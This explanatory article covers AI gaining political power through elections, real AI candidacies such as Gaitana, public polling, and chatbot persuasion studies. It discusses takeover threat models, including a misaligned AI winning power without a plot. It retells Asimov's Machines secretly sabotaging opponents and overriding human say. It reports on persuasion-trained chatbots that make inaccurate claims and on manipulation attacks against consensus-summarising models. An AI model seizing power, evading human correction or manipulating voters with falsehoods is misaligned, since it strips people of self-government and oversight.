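# AI systems gaining political power through elections, and whether rule by AI could be more just than rule by people

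## What it would mean for AI to take power through elections

An AI system would take power through elections if voters, parties and elected officials gradually and lawfully handed it public decisions until it made most of the government's decisions. The result would be AI rule, a government in which AI systems make the decisions that matter, whoever formally holds office. No country has AI rule today, but parts of it exist. Public agencies use software to look for tax evaders and calculate benefits. Artists and business people in several countries have put forward AI candidates, presenting an AI system to voters as the candidate although the legal candidate is a person. In 2025 the Albanian government gave an AI system, Diella, the title of minister.

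Supporters of AI rule expect it to be less corrupt, fairer and better for the environment than government by people. Opponents expect it to concentrate power in whoever controls the AI systems and to end self-government.

### Five steps from tool to ruler

"AI in government" can mean anything from a benefits calculator to the computers of science fiction, so it helps to rank cases by how much of a decision the software makes.

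1. Tool. Software does a task that officials have defined. The US Social Security Administration uses algorithms to calculate benefits, as Bailey (2019), in *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?*, reports.
2. Adviser. Software recommends and a person decides. Some courts use algorithms in this way when they judge how to handle arrestees and prisoners.
3. AI candidate with a human proxy. The human proxy is the person who legally stands for or holds the office and promises to act as the AI system or its platform directs. Gaitana, in Colombia, is an example.
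4. Delegated decision-maker. Delegation is an official's handing of a decision, or of the work that settles it, to an AI system. The legal scholar Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, mentions a facial recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. Albania announced a role of this kind for Diella, in public purchasing.
5. Ruler. AI systems settle most public decisions, and people cannot in practice overrule them. The only examples are fictional, such as the Machines in Isaac Asimov's stories.

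A country need not take these steps in order. Albania appointed an AI minister although no AI had stood for election there. If a human proxy wins a seat and then ignores the AI's platform, the AI gains no power.

The line between adviser and delegated decision-maker is probably the most important one on the way to AI rule. Danaher describes it with three terms from the debate over military drones, which can be applied to a tax authority. With a human "in the loop", the software selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it sorts the data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses by itself, and officials choose whether to act on them. With humans "out of the loop", it does everything. But some systems rely on patterns too complex for anyone to put into words, and an official who cannot follow the reasoning will struggle to judge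 whether the advice is right. A system whose advice nobody can check is already close to making the decisions, even if no document records the change.

### Sudden seizure and lawful transfer

Much of the writing about AI taking power describes a sudden takeover rather than an election. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, becomes capable enough to defeat human resistance and takes control in one stroke. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive picture and finds it stated outright by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom a true existential catastrophe has to be a single moment of failure. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative picture, in which harms that individually seem merely social or ethical build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a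 related process in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

AI taking power through elections would be a gradual process, and it could happen without a conspiracy or a crime. In an invented example, a ministry that is short of staff buys a system to rank applications for housing grants. Officials can accept a ranking in a minute but must justify overruling it in writing, so they mostly accept. A party notices that the public trusts the rankings more than it trusts the minister, and promises at the next election to follow the system on the whole housing budget. The party wins, and parliament passes an act that makes the system's budget binding unless a large majority objects. Everyone has stayed within their powers and acted for an ordinary reason, and elections continue, but voters who dislike the housing budget can no longer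 vote out the system that drew it up.

The law may not stop an official from letting an AI system make their decisions. Constitutions tend to have many rules about who may hold office but few about whose advice officeholders may follow. Some legal systems forbid officials to act under another's dictation, which might apply to a minister who signs whatever an AI system proposes, but a legislature can often loosen such rules by an ordinary vote.

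A misaligned AI can come to power without any plot. Voters could lawfully elect people who defer to a system whose goals nobody understands, and the system would then already have the power it would otherwise have to seize in a sudden takeover. Good alignment would not remove the risk, because a system that does exactly what its owner intended may serve the owner at everyone else's expense.

It is less clear how far the drift would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. The step to AI as ruler depends heavily on that assumption, but delegation depends on it much less, since Massachusetts managed it with software more than a decade old.

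*Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, put elected non-human officials far in the future but treated as plausible a party founded by an AI, with its own platform and human candidates who win seats. The essay's larger concern was that people might not notice when AI takes over political work, because neither a campaign nor the consultant it replaces with an AI has much reason to announce the change.

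### From Asimov to "algocracy"

The idea is much older than the technology. Two stories in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) deal with it. In "Evidence", first published in a magazine in 1946, prosecutor Stephen Byerley runs for mayor, and his opponent spreads the charge that he is a robot. A built-in law forbids Asimov's robots to harm a human being, so Byerley could refute the charge by hitting someone. When a heckler at a speech dares him to, he does. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, declares him human, and he wins. Calvin later remarks to him that a robot may hit a man if the man is another robot.

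In Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence", Susan Calvin says she would prefer a robot in office because it would be incapable "of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice", which is close to the modern case for AI rule. She adds that a robot mayor would step down after a decent term, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. The voters may have got an excellent mayor, but they never chose to have a robot, since the winning campaign depended on convincing them that he was not one.

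In "The Evitable Conflict" Byerley has become World Co-ordinator, the head of a planetary government, while four great computers called the Machines manage the economy. He notices small faults, such as a surplus of twenty thousand long tons of steel and a canal in Mexico that is two months late. He suspects that a society of industrialists hostile to the Machines is ignoring their instructions, and he wants to outlaw it. Calvin tells him not to bother. The Machines cannot enforce obedience, but they allow for an executive's habit of disobeying when they calculate their next answers. Calvin thinks the Machines caused the faults deliberately to remove their opponents from their posts, as gently as possible, because the First Law has come to protect humanity as a whole and humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed the Machines. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future,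 and Calvin replies that it never really had any.

Both sides of the debate over rule by AI could cite Asimov's story. Wars have ended and the economy runs well, but the world's highest official, who may himself be a robot, can neither find out what the Machines are doing nor stop them. People voted for him, but he has little influence over events, and nobody voted for the Machines. The story gives no reason to expect real AI systems to be benevolent, because Asimov simply stipulates the laws that make the Machines so.

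Half a century later, artists tried the idea on a real electorate. For the Polish presidential election of 2000, the Gdańsk collective C.U.K.T. (the Central Office of Technical Culture) invented a virtual candidate, Wiktoria Cukt, who ran under the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". The candidate appeared on billboards and magazine covers, and Gorządek (2015) recalls in *Wiktoria Cukt* that television, radio and the press cheered the campaign on. *Wiktoria Cukt 2.0*, a page by the Warsaw art centre Ujazdowski Castle, describes the original as a "summator of public opinion". Internet users could shape the candidate's views through software the group offered. The campaign was also satire, and MFRU's *Post Soviet Cyberfeminism on Cybernetic Governance* quotes the artists as saying "whomever we choose, we will be choosing a Wiktoria Cukt".

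One of the artists, Piotr Wyrzykowski, revived the candidate in 2024 as a chatbot. The 2000 version took its policies from citizens and removed only the politicians. The chatbot's makers call it a sovereign digital entity, and its listed principles include both electronic direct democracy and the removal of human factors from decision-making, which seem to conflict. There are similar projects elsewhere. Ujazdowski Castle's *AI Authority of Art* (2025) records a "Synthetic Summit" of nine AI-led parties from around the world, held in the Danish city of Aarhus that spring.

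The word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm, came out of research on office work. Aneesh (2002) used it in *Technologically Coded Authority*, a Stanford working paper, four years before the book that usually gets credit for it. Aneesh had interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India to explain how companies kept control of their workers while cutting layers of managers. Aneesh argued that control had moved into the software. Bureaucracy relies on rules that staff accept as binding, and surveillance relies on watching them, but in an algocracy the code arranges the work so that there is only one way to do it. For example, a bank teller filling in a form on a screen cannot type the address where the phone number goes. Aneesh thought this kind of authority hardly needs anyone to accept it as legitimate, because it leaves people no alternative to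 compare it with.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doesn't see AI as a new kind of ruler. He argues in Bailey's article that bureaucracies are already algorithms written by technocrats, and that automation simply removes the bureaucrats and the paper. This seems to overlook that a clerk can bend a rule in a hard case, delay, or talk to a newspaper, while the teller's form allows none of that.

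Danaher later brought the term "algocracy" into political philosophy. Most people now use it in his sense, to mean rule by algorithm, in which computer systems structure or make public decisions and leave little room for human participation. He deliberately excluded computers that seize a government for their own ends. Algocracy can be limited to some routine decisions. It becomes AI rule when it extends to the most important ones.

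### Could it happen, and would it be just?

Whether AI systems could gain power through elections and whether their rule would be just are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the other. AI systems might be likely to win power and then govern badly, or they might govern better than any human government and never win a seat. People confuse the two questions when they treat the claim that AI rule is coming as a reason to support it, or the claim that it would be wrong as a reason to think voters would never choose it. The first question depends on evidence about ballots, voters and how officials behave. The second also depends on a standard of justice, because two people who agree on every fact about how an AI governs may still disagree about what makes a government just.

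The outcome argument is the view that the best government is the one that produces the best results, whoever runs it. On this view, if an AI system awarded contracts without bribes and treated like cases alike more reliably than ministers do, it should govern in their place. The argument resembles the older idea of epistocracy, rule by those who know most. Bailey asks whether, if rule by experts is good, rule by impartial, infallible computers would be better. Without the assumption of infallibility, the argument depends on how actual systems perform. It also depends on some agreement about what counts as a good result, which is partly what elections are for. Danaher points out that the standard, taken alone, could excuse cruelty to witnesses if cruelty made verdicts more accurate, and doubts that anybody holds it in pure form.

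The other standard is self-government, in which people rule themselves as equals, and which is valued for more than its results. An adult whose wise guardian makes every decision for her may live better than she would have alone, but most people would still say that she had lost something. On this view a vote is each person's equal share in deciding, whether or not it helps to find the right policy, so people lose something under AI rule even when all its decisions are good. However, a procedure can respect everyone, let everyone take part and still produce a terrible decision. A sceptic can also repeat Calvin's reply to Byerley and ask how much say ordinary voters have now. Danaher gives weight to both results and participation, and concludes that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of government even where it performs well. A harder case is an electorate that freely votes for AI rule. It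 governs itself in making that choice, but whether it still does so afterwards depends on whether it can vote the AI out.

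## How an AI candidate runs for office

So far every AI candidate has needed a human proxy, because election law allows only people to run. Supporters are therefore trusting both the system that chooses the positions and the proxy's promise to follow them. Gaitana, which ran for the Colombian Congress in March 2026, is the best example of how this works, because its makers explained each step to reporters and the candidacy reached the ballot.

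### The person on the form

Gaitana, an AI candidate in Colombia's legislative elections, appeared in campaign videos as a blue-skinned woman in feathers with a synthetic voice. It was named after the indigenous leader of a sixteenth-century revolt against the Spanish conquest. Carlos Redondo, a mechatronics engineer from the Zenú people of Colombia's Caribbean coast, built the system. El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026) traces it to a platform on which young Zenú voted on how to spend local budgets, while the software summarised the proposals and organised the discussion. Redondo says he was digitising an old custom in which the chief goes from house to house seeking agreement instead of giving orders.

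Redondo first tried to register a movement run entirely by AI. Blu Radio reports that the National Electoral Council (CNE) refused twice and considered the plan unconstitutional. It then accepted a hybrid in which Redondo stood for the Senate and Alba Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera Katío people, stood for the House of Representatives, both with the endorsement of an indigenous movement, ACMIZSAM. El Espectador (2026) reports instead that Redondo qualified by collecting signatures. The ballot showed the logo "IA", Spanish for AI. According to La Nación's *Quién es “Gaitana”*, an official at the Registraduría, the agency that runs Colombian elections, told AFP that in law this was simply a candidate who campaigned through AI.

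Redondo and Rincón were competing for seats that Colombia sets aside for indigenous peoples. One obstacle to registering the software itself is that only a person can meet the constitution's conditions for the Senate seats. Article 171, quoted in an order by the electoral council (CNE, 2026), requires candidates to have held traditional authority in their community or led an indigenous organisation. The council enforces such rules, and the order comes from a case over whether to cancel another candidate's registration for the indigenous House seat on the ground that he lacked the standing to represent indigenous communities. Colombian law has no comparable test for the software that a candidate promises to follow.

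The campaign claimed much more in its publicity than in its paperwork. laSexta's *Gaitana, la primera política generada por IA* quotes the campaign calling itself the first political movement "100%" generated with AI. When Blu Radio asked Redondo whether this might mislead voters, he said the campaign had begun with a phase of mystery, which had helped some videos pass a million views, and would move on to phases of revelation and teaching. After the election his co-founder, Natalia Aase, complained that local media had talked about an AI going to Congress when humans were leading the project. She described the legal position fairly, but the campaign had benefited a good deal from the misunderstanding.

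### From a bill to a vote

Suppose Congress is about to vote on a health reform. An operator uploads the bill to the platform, and the software shortens it. Redondo told the French broadcaster RFI, in an interview that Búsqueda's *Colombia* carries, that a 200-page law would become five infographics. These go out to the members, more than 10,000 by his count, who reply with their opinions. The software reduces each opinion to a yes or a no and counts them. The proxy then votes in the chamber with whichever side has 50 per cent plus one.

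Members can also propose laws. The software circulates each proposal and collects the responses, and if it finds a consensus, the proposal becomes a bill for the proxy to introduce. For example, Redondo said in La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* that a group of trans women in Bogotá who do sex work had used the tool to settle disputes among themselves and over their identity documents, and that their agreements would have become bills.

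The project also records each decision on Ethereum, KienyKe reports. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that nobody can quietly alter an entry. Anyone could therefore compare the recorded decision with the proxy's vote in Congress and see whether the proxy obeyed. But the record doesn't show whether the process behind the decision was sound. An entry could show that 5,200 members voted yes and 4,800 voted no even if the infographics had been misleading, the software had misread 500 opinions, or 1,000 of the accounts had been fake. El País' *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial para ganar una curul* raised a similar doubt before the election, noting that it was unclear how the project would guarantee the transparency of its digital voting.

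In this design the members decide whether a law is good, but the software chooses what they read and interprets what they write, and both can change the result. For example, a hypothetical 200-page bill might raise pensions and, in a clause near the end, shorten the consultation that companies owe indigenous communities before opening a mine. If the five infographics cover only pensions, members who approve the bill may not know that their proxy will also vote to shorten the consultation. A member who finds the clause might write "yes, but only if this clause is removed", which the software has to record as a yes or a no. Redondo admitted to RFI that the technology still had limits in handling a wide range of opinions and in data security.

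Another problem, which better software wouldn't fix, is that an ordinary Colombian bill goes through four debates, and its text can change in each. If members approve a bill in March, the proxy still has little idea how to vote in May on an amendment proposed an hour earlier. The platform would have to poll its members again very quickly, or the proxy would have to guess.

Aase told Acosta (2026), in *Gaitana IA*, that the system is "participatory" AI, not generative AI like ChatGPT, because it only organises what users supply. That may be accurate for the discussion forum, but it is less convincing for the summaries, because turning 200 pages into five pictures requires deciding what to leave out.

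RFI also asked what would happen if most users were saboteurs. Redondo answered that this would take about 6,000 people, and that if they did form a majority, he and Rincón would have to respect the result. That figure is based on everyone on the platform voting on every bill. Aase gave a much lower threshold, saying that at least 100 people must approve a decision. On a bill that few members open, a hundred organised accounts might supply both the minimum and the majority. Aase argued that nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. That addresses bribery well, but it does little about saboteurs who join the platform themselves. The project planned to give priority to registered users who had passed an identity check, which would help against fake accounts.

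An attacker may not need many accounts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), studies attacks in which someone submits text crafted to manipulate the language model and shift the consensus it reports. Any platform that uses a language model to reduce thousands of comments to one position could face this kind of attack.

### What binds the proxy

El Espectador reports that whoever held the seats could decide only on the basis of the consensus. Redondo's reply about saboteurs was just as strict. Aase was looser, telling Acosta that once an initiative had reached consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". Proxies who must always obey offer no protection against a captured platform, but letting them use judgment makes them ordinary politicians with an unusual way of consulting supporters.

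Redondo spoke of a promise and named no penalty for breaking it. It is hard to see what penalty the law would allow, because many constitutions protect legislators from this sort of instruction. Denmark's binds members of parliament only to their own convictions, not to directions from voters. France's declares any binding mandate void. The British House of Commons resolved in 1947 that members must not enter contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom to act in Parliament. Colombia's constitution is less explicit, but it has members of Congress represent the people as a whole and makes them politically accountable for how they do so. These rules exist to keep legislators open to persuasion and hard to buy. They also make a pledge to obey an AI platform a campaign promise like any other, which the proxy can break after taking the seat.

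Article 259 of Colombia's constitution binds mayors and governors, but not senators, to the programme they registered as candidates, and voters can hold a referendum to remove one who abandons it. A mayor elected on an AI's behalf might therefore find it harder than a senator to disregard its decisions, if a court accepted "I will do what the platform decides" as a programme. Nobody has tested this. Redondo told La República that the team had no clear strategy yet for the coming local elections.

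Voters would still be able to see from the ledger that the proxy had broken the promise, and they could respond at the next election, four years later. They have roughly the same power over every member of Congress, but the ledger would give them better evidence.

The proxy is also legally free to refuse a disastrous instruction, but refusing well requires knowing what is in the bill. Redondo told RFI that the project's statutes gave up the staff a member of Congress normally gets, because Gaitana would not need them. Those staff could have read the 200 pages and told the proxy that the infographics had missed something. Without them, the proxy would have very little basis for overruling the platform.

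### The defeat

Gaitana won no seat. In the official count, the ACMIZSAM list received 838 votes for the Senate, 0.3 per cent of the 276,581 valid votes in the indigenous constituency, and came ninth of ten lists. The two winning lists received 88,116 and 73,203 votes, and about 34,000 people voted for none of the lists. Acosta gives a higher figure for the campaign, under 3,000 votes, but does not divide it between the Senate and the House, so it may include the votes for Rincón on the House ballot.

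Redondo's explanation in the La República interview was that established politicians had opposed a tool that could watch over them, and that sensational attacks had played on religious worries and concerns about AI's water use. He said Latin America was probably not fully ready. He also said the project had fallen from first to fourth in voting intentions, but he named no poll, and fourth place does not match the Senate count.

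Hostile publicity may have lost the list some votes, but it can't account for a result this low. The platform claimed more than 10,000 users. Even if all 838 Senate votes came from users, fewer than one user in eleven voted for the list. Age partly explains this. Aase said that community members between 14 and 25 had developed the tool. The youngest of them could not vote, and polls cited by RFI found that only a third of Colombians under 24 planned to. Redondo conceded that the tool had mostly reached people on middle or high incomes and that poorer communities with little internet access had not taken it up, a challenge he said the team had failed to solve. This limited reach weakens the project's central claim as well as its campaign, because a majority on the platform was unlikely to resemble a majority of the indigenous peoples whose seats the list was contesting.

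The ballot was an obstacle too. Any Colombian could vote for the indigenous lists, but only by asking for a separate ballot. Each person got a single Senate ballot, national or indigenous, according to the Registraduría's voter leaflet, *Tarjetas electorales para las elecciones del 8 de marzo de 2026*. A student in Bogotá who liked the videos had to give up any say over the 100 national seats to support Gaitana. The indigenous ballot also included established indigenous parties, with communities that had voted for them for years. Carranza Castellanos (2026), in *7mo informe de observacion sobre la financiacion de campanas Congreso 2026*, counted ten lists and 25 candidates for two seats.

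### Earlier AI candidates

Before Polish artists put forward Wiktoria Cukt in 2000, virtual candidates existed only in fiction. Several attempts from 2017 onwards used actual software, and they differ most in what the software was supposed to do.

| Candidacy | Year | Legal form | Who would decide | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mayor, Tama, Japan | 2018 | Michihito Matsuda stood in person | AI would assess residents' requests and city data; Matsuda would hold the office | About 4,000 (roughly 9%) |
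| AI mayor, Tama, Japan | 2022 | Matsuda again | The same idea | Not elected |
| SAM, New Zealand | Announced 2017 for the 2020 election | No registered candidate | A chatbot would collect voters' views and represent them | None; never on the ballot |
| Alisa, Russia | 2018 | No registered candidate | No stated procedure | None; never on the ballot |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark | 2022 | A party with human founders, which did not qualify for the ballot | AI generated the platform from the texts of fringe parties | None |
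| AI Steve, Brighton, UK | 2024 | Steve Endacott stood in person | Local people would approve policies that the AI helped to draft | 179 (0.3%) |
| VIC, Cheyenne, US | 2024 | Victor Miller stood in person | The AI, with Miller carrying out its decisions | 327 (about 3%) |
| Gaitana, Colombia | 2026 | Redondo and Rincón stood in person | Platform members, by majority | 838 for the Senate (0.3%) |

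Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, received no votes in Russia's March 2018 presidential election because it was not on the ballot. Some accounts wrongly credit it with a large share of the vote against Vladimir Putin. In December 2017 a website invited people to back it for president, and tens of thousands clicked to do so, but these clicks were not ballots. Russian law requires a presidential candidate to be a citizen of at least 35, and all eight candidates in the official results were people. Putin won with about 77 per cent.

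SAM, Gaitana and AI Steve mainly used software to collect opinions. Endacott, the businessman behind AI Steve, let voters talk to an AI version of himself at any hour. The software turned the conversations into draft policies, local volunteers scored them, and Endacott promised to follow the outcome in Parliament. As with Gaitana, people were supposed to make the final decision, and the software influenced it by framing the question. Whether such a system is an AI candidate is debatable, since it is closer to a permanent referendum in which an AI drafts the proposals.

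The Synthetic Party, founded in 2022 by Danish artists and researchers, gave its software a larger role. The founders trained a model on texts that fringe parties had published since 1970, hoping to speak for the roughly one-fifth of Danes who do not vote. The chatbot Leader Lars presented the resulting policies, some of which contradicted each other. No voter had approved the platform. Non-voters could at most recognise their own views in it, and the founders could not find out whether they did, because the party got only a handful of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to be on the ballot.

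Matsuda proposed an AI mayor for Tama that would collect residents' requests, weigh them against each other and find balanced policies. A system that does this is making policy, because counting opinions does not determine how to balance a new bus route against a school repair.

Miller's campaign is the clearest case of a candidate offering voters an AI to govern them. He told voters in Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, that VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a customised version of ChatGPT, would make the decisions and he would carry them out. State and county officials objected that only a person could hold the office, and Miller went on the ballot as the candidate.

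Then OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off Miller's access for breaking its rules against using the service in political campaigns. In the middle of the race, a private company had removed the candidate voters had heard about, while Miller, the legal candidate, stayed on the ballot. OpenAI may have been right to enforce its rules, but if it had done so after a victory, Cheyenne would have had a mayor who had campaigned entirely on letting an AI make the decisions and could no longer use it. Redondo boasted that Gaitana was free of "techno-feudalism", and running it on the project's own three small servers does reduce the danger of a company cutting it off. But he told Blu Radio that the avatar was an American product, because Colombia lacked the technology to make one.

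### Press attention and votes

All of these candidates received far more coverage than their vote totals would suggest. The simplest explanation is that much of the audience could not vote for them. Newspapers and broadcasters in Spain, Argentina, Uruguay and Peru covered Gaitana, but their home audiences could vote in the Colombian election only if they were Colombian citizens. Foreign coverage of a mayoral race in Cheyenne also reached people who could not vote there. A robot running for office is an interesting story whether or not it has any chance, so the amount of press coverage is a poor measure of support. SAM, Alisa and the Synthetic Party could not turn attention into votes because they were not on the ballot.

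The vote totals are weak evidence of how voters view AI in politics. An independent with no party, little money and no local organisation usually gets a few hundred votes in a British constituency, and Endacott's 179 would have been unremarkable without any AI. Matsuda's 9 per cent in 2018 is the best result in the table, but he had only two opponents, one of them the sitting mayor, so protest voters had few other choices. Surveys find a sizeable minority of people open to AI taking political decisions, far more than have voted for any of these candidates. Separating distrust of the AI from indifference to an unknown proxy would require a well-known party to make the pledge that Redondo and Miller made.

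## Why voters might choose an AI, and how AI can sway them

Some voters may already prefer an AI to politicians, and AI systems may persuade others to vote for one during the campaign. Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of AI in government but few would act on it. Experiments show that a short conversation with a chatbot can change how people say they will vote. In a real campaign, though, only about one voter in a hundred has such a conversation, judging by texting companies' own figures.

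### What people tell pollsters

The best-known surveys come from IE University in Spain, which has questioned Europeans about technology every year since 2019. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents said they would rather have AI than politicians make important decisions about running their country. The share was a third in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to the university's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a sample of 2,500 adults.

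Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reported a much higher figure, with 51 per cent of Europeans in favour of having fewer national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in Britain. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. Europeans aged 25 to 34 were the most supportive, at about 60 per cent, while most people over 55 were opposed. The Next Web puts the sample at 2,769. If that was split evenly among the survey's 11 countries, each had about 250 respondents, so a national figure could easily be six points too high or too low.

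IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked respondents to imagine an app that knew their political opinions and suggested candidates, and to say whether they would trust it to vote on their behalf. Twenty-one per cent said they would. The share was 35 per cent among those aged 18 to 24 and 9 per cent among those over 65.

Global Dialogues, an online project covering about 70 countries, asks people how AI compares with their representatives. *Democracy and AI* (2025), by the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that runs Global Dialogues, reports that 58 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants, only 37 per cent agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. The wording may have changed, and the participants are not a representative sample (two-thirds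 of those in the ninth round were under 35), so the lower figure is not good evidence that support collapsed.

Respondents in the ninth round also said how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled. 3.7 per cent chose to have an AI decide for them, a tenth of the share who thought an AI might decide better than their representatives. Evidently, most people who think an AI might decide better than a politician still don't want it to rule them.

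### How people judge decisions made by AI

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* describes an experiment in which 572 people judged EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, and by the two together. The researchers distinguished three grounds on which people might accept or object to a decision: whether citizens have a say (input legitimacy), whether the process is fair and understandable (throughput legitimacy), and whether the results are good (output legitimacy).

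In a 2020 experiment on EU budget decisions, participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and results no worse when politicians worked with an AI than when politicians decided alone. They tended to see decisions made by an AI alone as illegitimate. The size of these differences may have changed, since most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2020, and may not be the same for decisions closer to daily life than EU budgets.

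Later surveys show the same preference for keeping a person involved. When IE University asked in 2024 about letting AI decide who gets welfare benefits and how much, 12 per cent accepted a fully automatic system, 46 per cent accepted one with human supervision, and 41 per cent opposed both. For parole, 64 per cent opposed any use of AI.

Better performance would not remove all of this resistance. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 71 per cent still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 66 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should decide because humans live with the consequences. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, a survey of 3,010 adults in ten countries, 90 per cent preferred a human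 boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. People deal with a boss more personally than with a government, so that result may exaggerate the resistance to AI in politics. But it shows that many people want more from those in charge than correct decisions.

### Why a yes to a pollster is not a vote

The 51 per cent figure from IE University's 2021 survey is the most likely to mislead, partly because of how the question was designed. It combined two proposals, cutting the number of parliamentarians and putting an AI in their place, so a respondent who only wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to say yes. It also stipulated that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which a real voter could not be sure of. It had no "don't know" option, although several other questions in the survey did. Only 16 per cent were strongly in favour, and the other 35 per cent were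 somewhat in favour. In Britain, 4 per cent were strongly in favour, and AI Steve got 0.3 per cent of the vote.

Other answers in the 2021 survey also make it hard to take the 51 per cent literally. Only about a third of Europeans would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments, and 15 per cent would choose a robot to drive them home. It seems odd to refuse a robot driver but want an algorithm to vote on laws. My best guess is that the parliament question measured annoyance with parliamentarians.

 

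Asked what would do most to improve their belief in democracy, Europeans in the survey put ending corruption first. Respondents can say yes to an algorithm as a protest, without any consequence.

Pollsters ask people to compare an ideal AI with politicians in general, but voters in an election choose between an unknown human proxy for the AI and named parties, some of which they already like. Voters who back the AI also give up the chance to keep a disliked party out. Young people are the keenest on AI, but in most countries they vote less than older people.

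The 3.7 per cent from Global Dialogues probably understates support for an AI candidate, because half of the respondents chose to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, an option no parliamentary ballot offers. Only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to decide for them, so about three in ten of those who wanted anyone else to decide picked the AI. That group is little more than a hundred people, too small to support a forecast, but the result suggests that some of the reluctance to be governed by an AI is reluctance to be governed by anyone.

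The surveys suggest that a candidate who promises to obey an AI would start with few supporters. A party that promises to let AI make decisions under human supervision could appeal to about half the electorate on some subjects, and it would not need to call itself an AI party.

### Chatbots that change minds

An AI could add to that following by persuading voters. Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025, and the psychologist David Rand worked on both. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat with a bot arguing for one of the two leading candidates, and measured support on a 100-point scale.

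A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her, while one that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters about one and a half points towards him. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that shifts among opposing voters reached ten points in Canada and Poland. When asked how they would vote if the election were that day, about one in 25 Americans switched to the bot's candidate, compared with one in ten Canadians and Poles. Americans had spent nine years forming opinions of Trump, which probably made them harder for a chatbot to persuade.

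*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that one of the studies found a chat with a chatbot roughly four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. That effect is still modest, because television ads for presidential candidates change very few minds.

The other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, tested what makes a bot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training that rewarded persuasive replies raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27 per cent. Using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The bots were most persuasive when they packed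 their replies with facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues also found that bots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

Those claims were not always true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the bots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the three-country experiments, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand attributes this to the material the models learned from. A campaign that trains its bot only to win votes may therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

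Rand told the news agency AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, and that effects lasting a month are comparatively rare in social science.

None of the candidates in these experiments was an AI. Voters might be more suspicious of a bot that urged them to elect a bot, because it would seem to have an interest in the outcome. But it might also be more persuasive than a human advocate, since a patient and well-informed conversation would show voters what they would be getting.

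### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns used this kind of conversation on real voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first text message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI uses campaign-approved material to answer questions about taxes or policing, and it records what the voter cares about so the campaign can adjust its later messages. One vendor, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than a hundred in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July.

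Some candidates use AI in their campaigns even though they dislike it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Refusing to use AI puts a candidate with few volunteers at a large disadvantage.

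Most people who receive the texts ignore them. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients have a long conversation. CBS News reports that one firm counted more than 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts, or about 1.2 per cent. These companies have a commercial interest in reporting high rates, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

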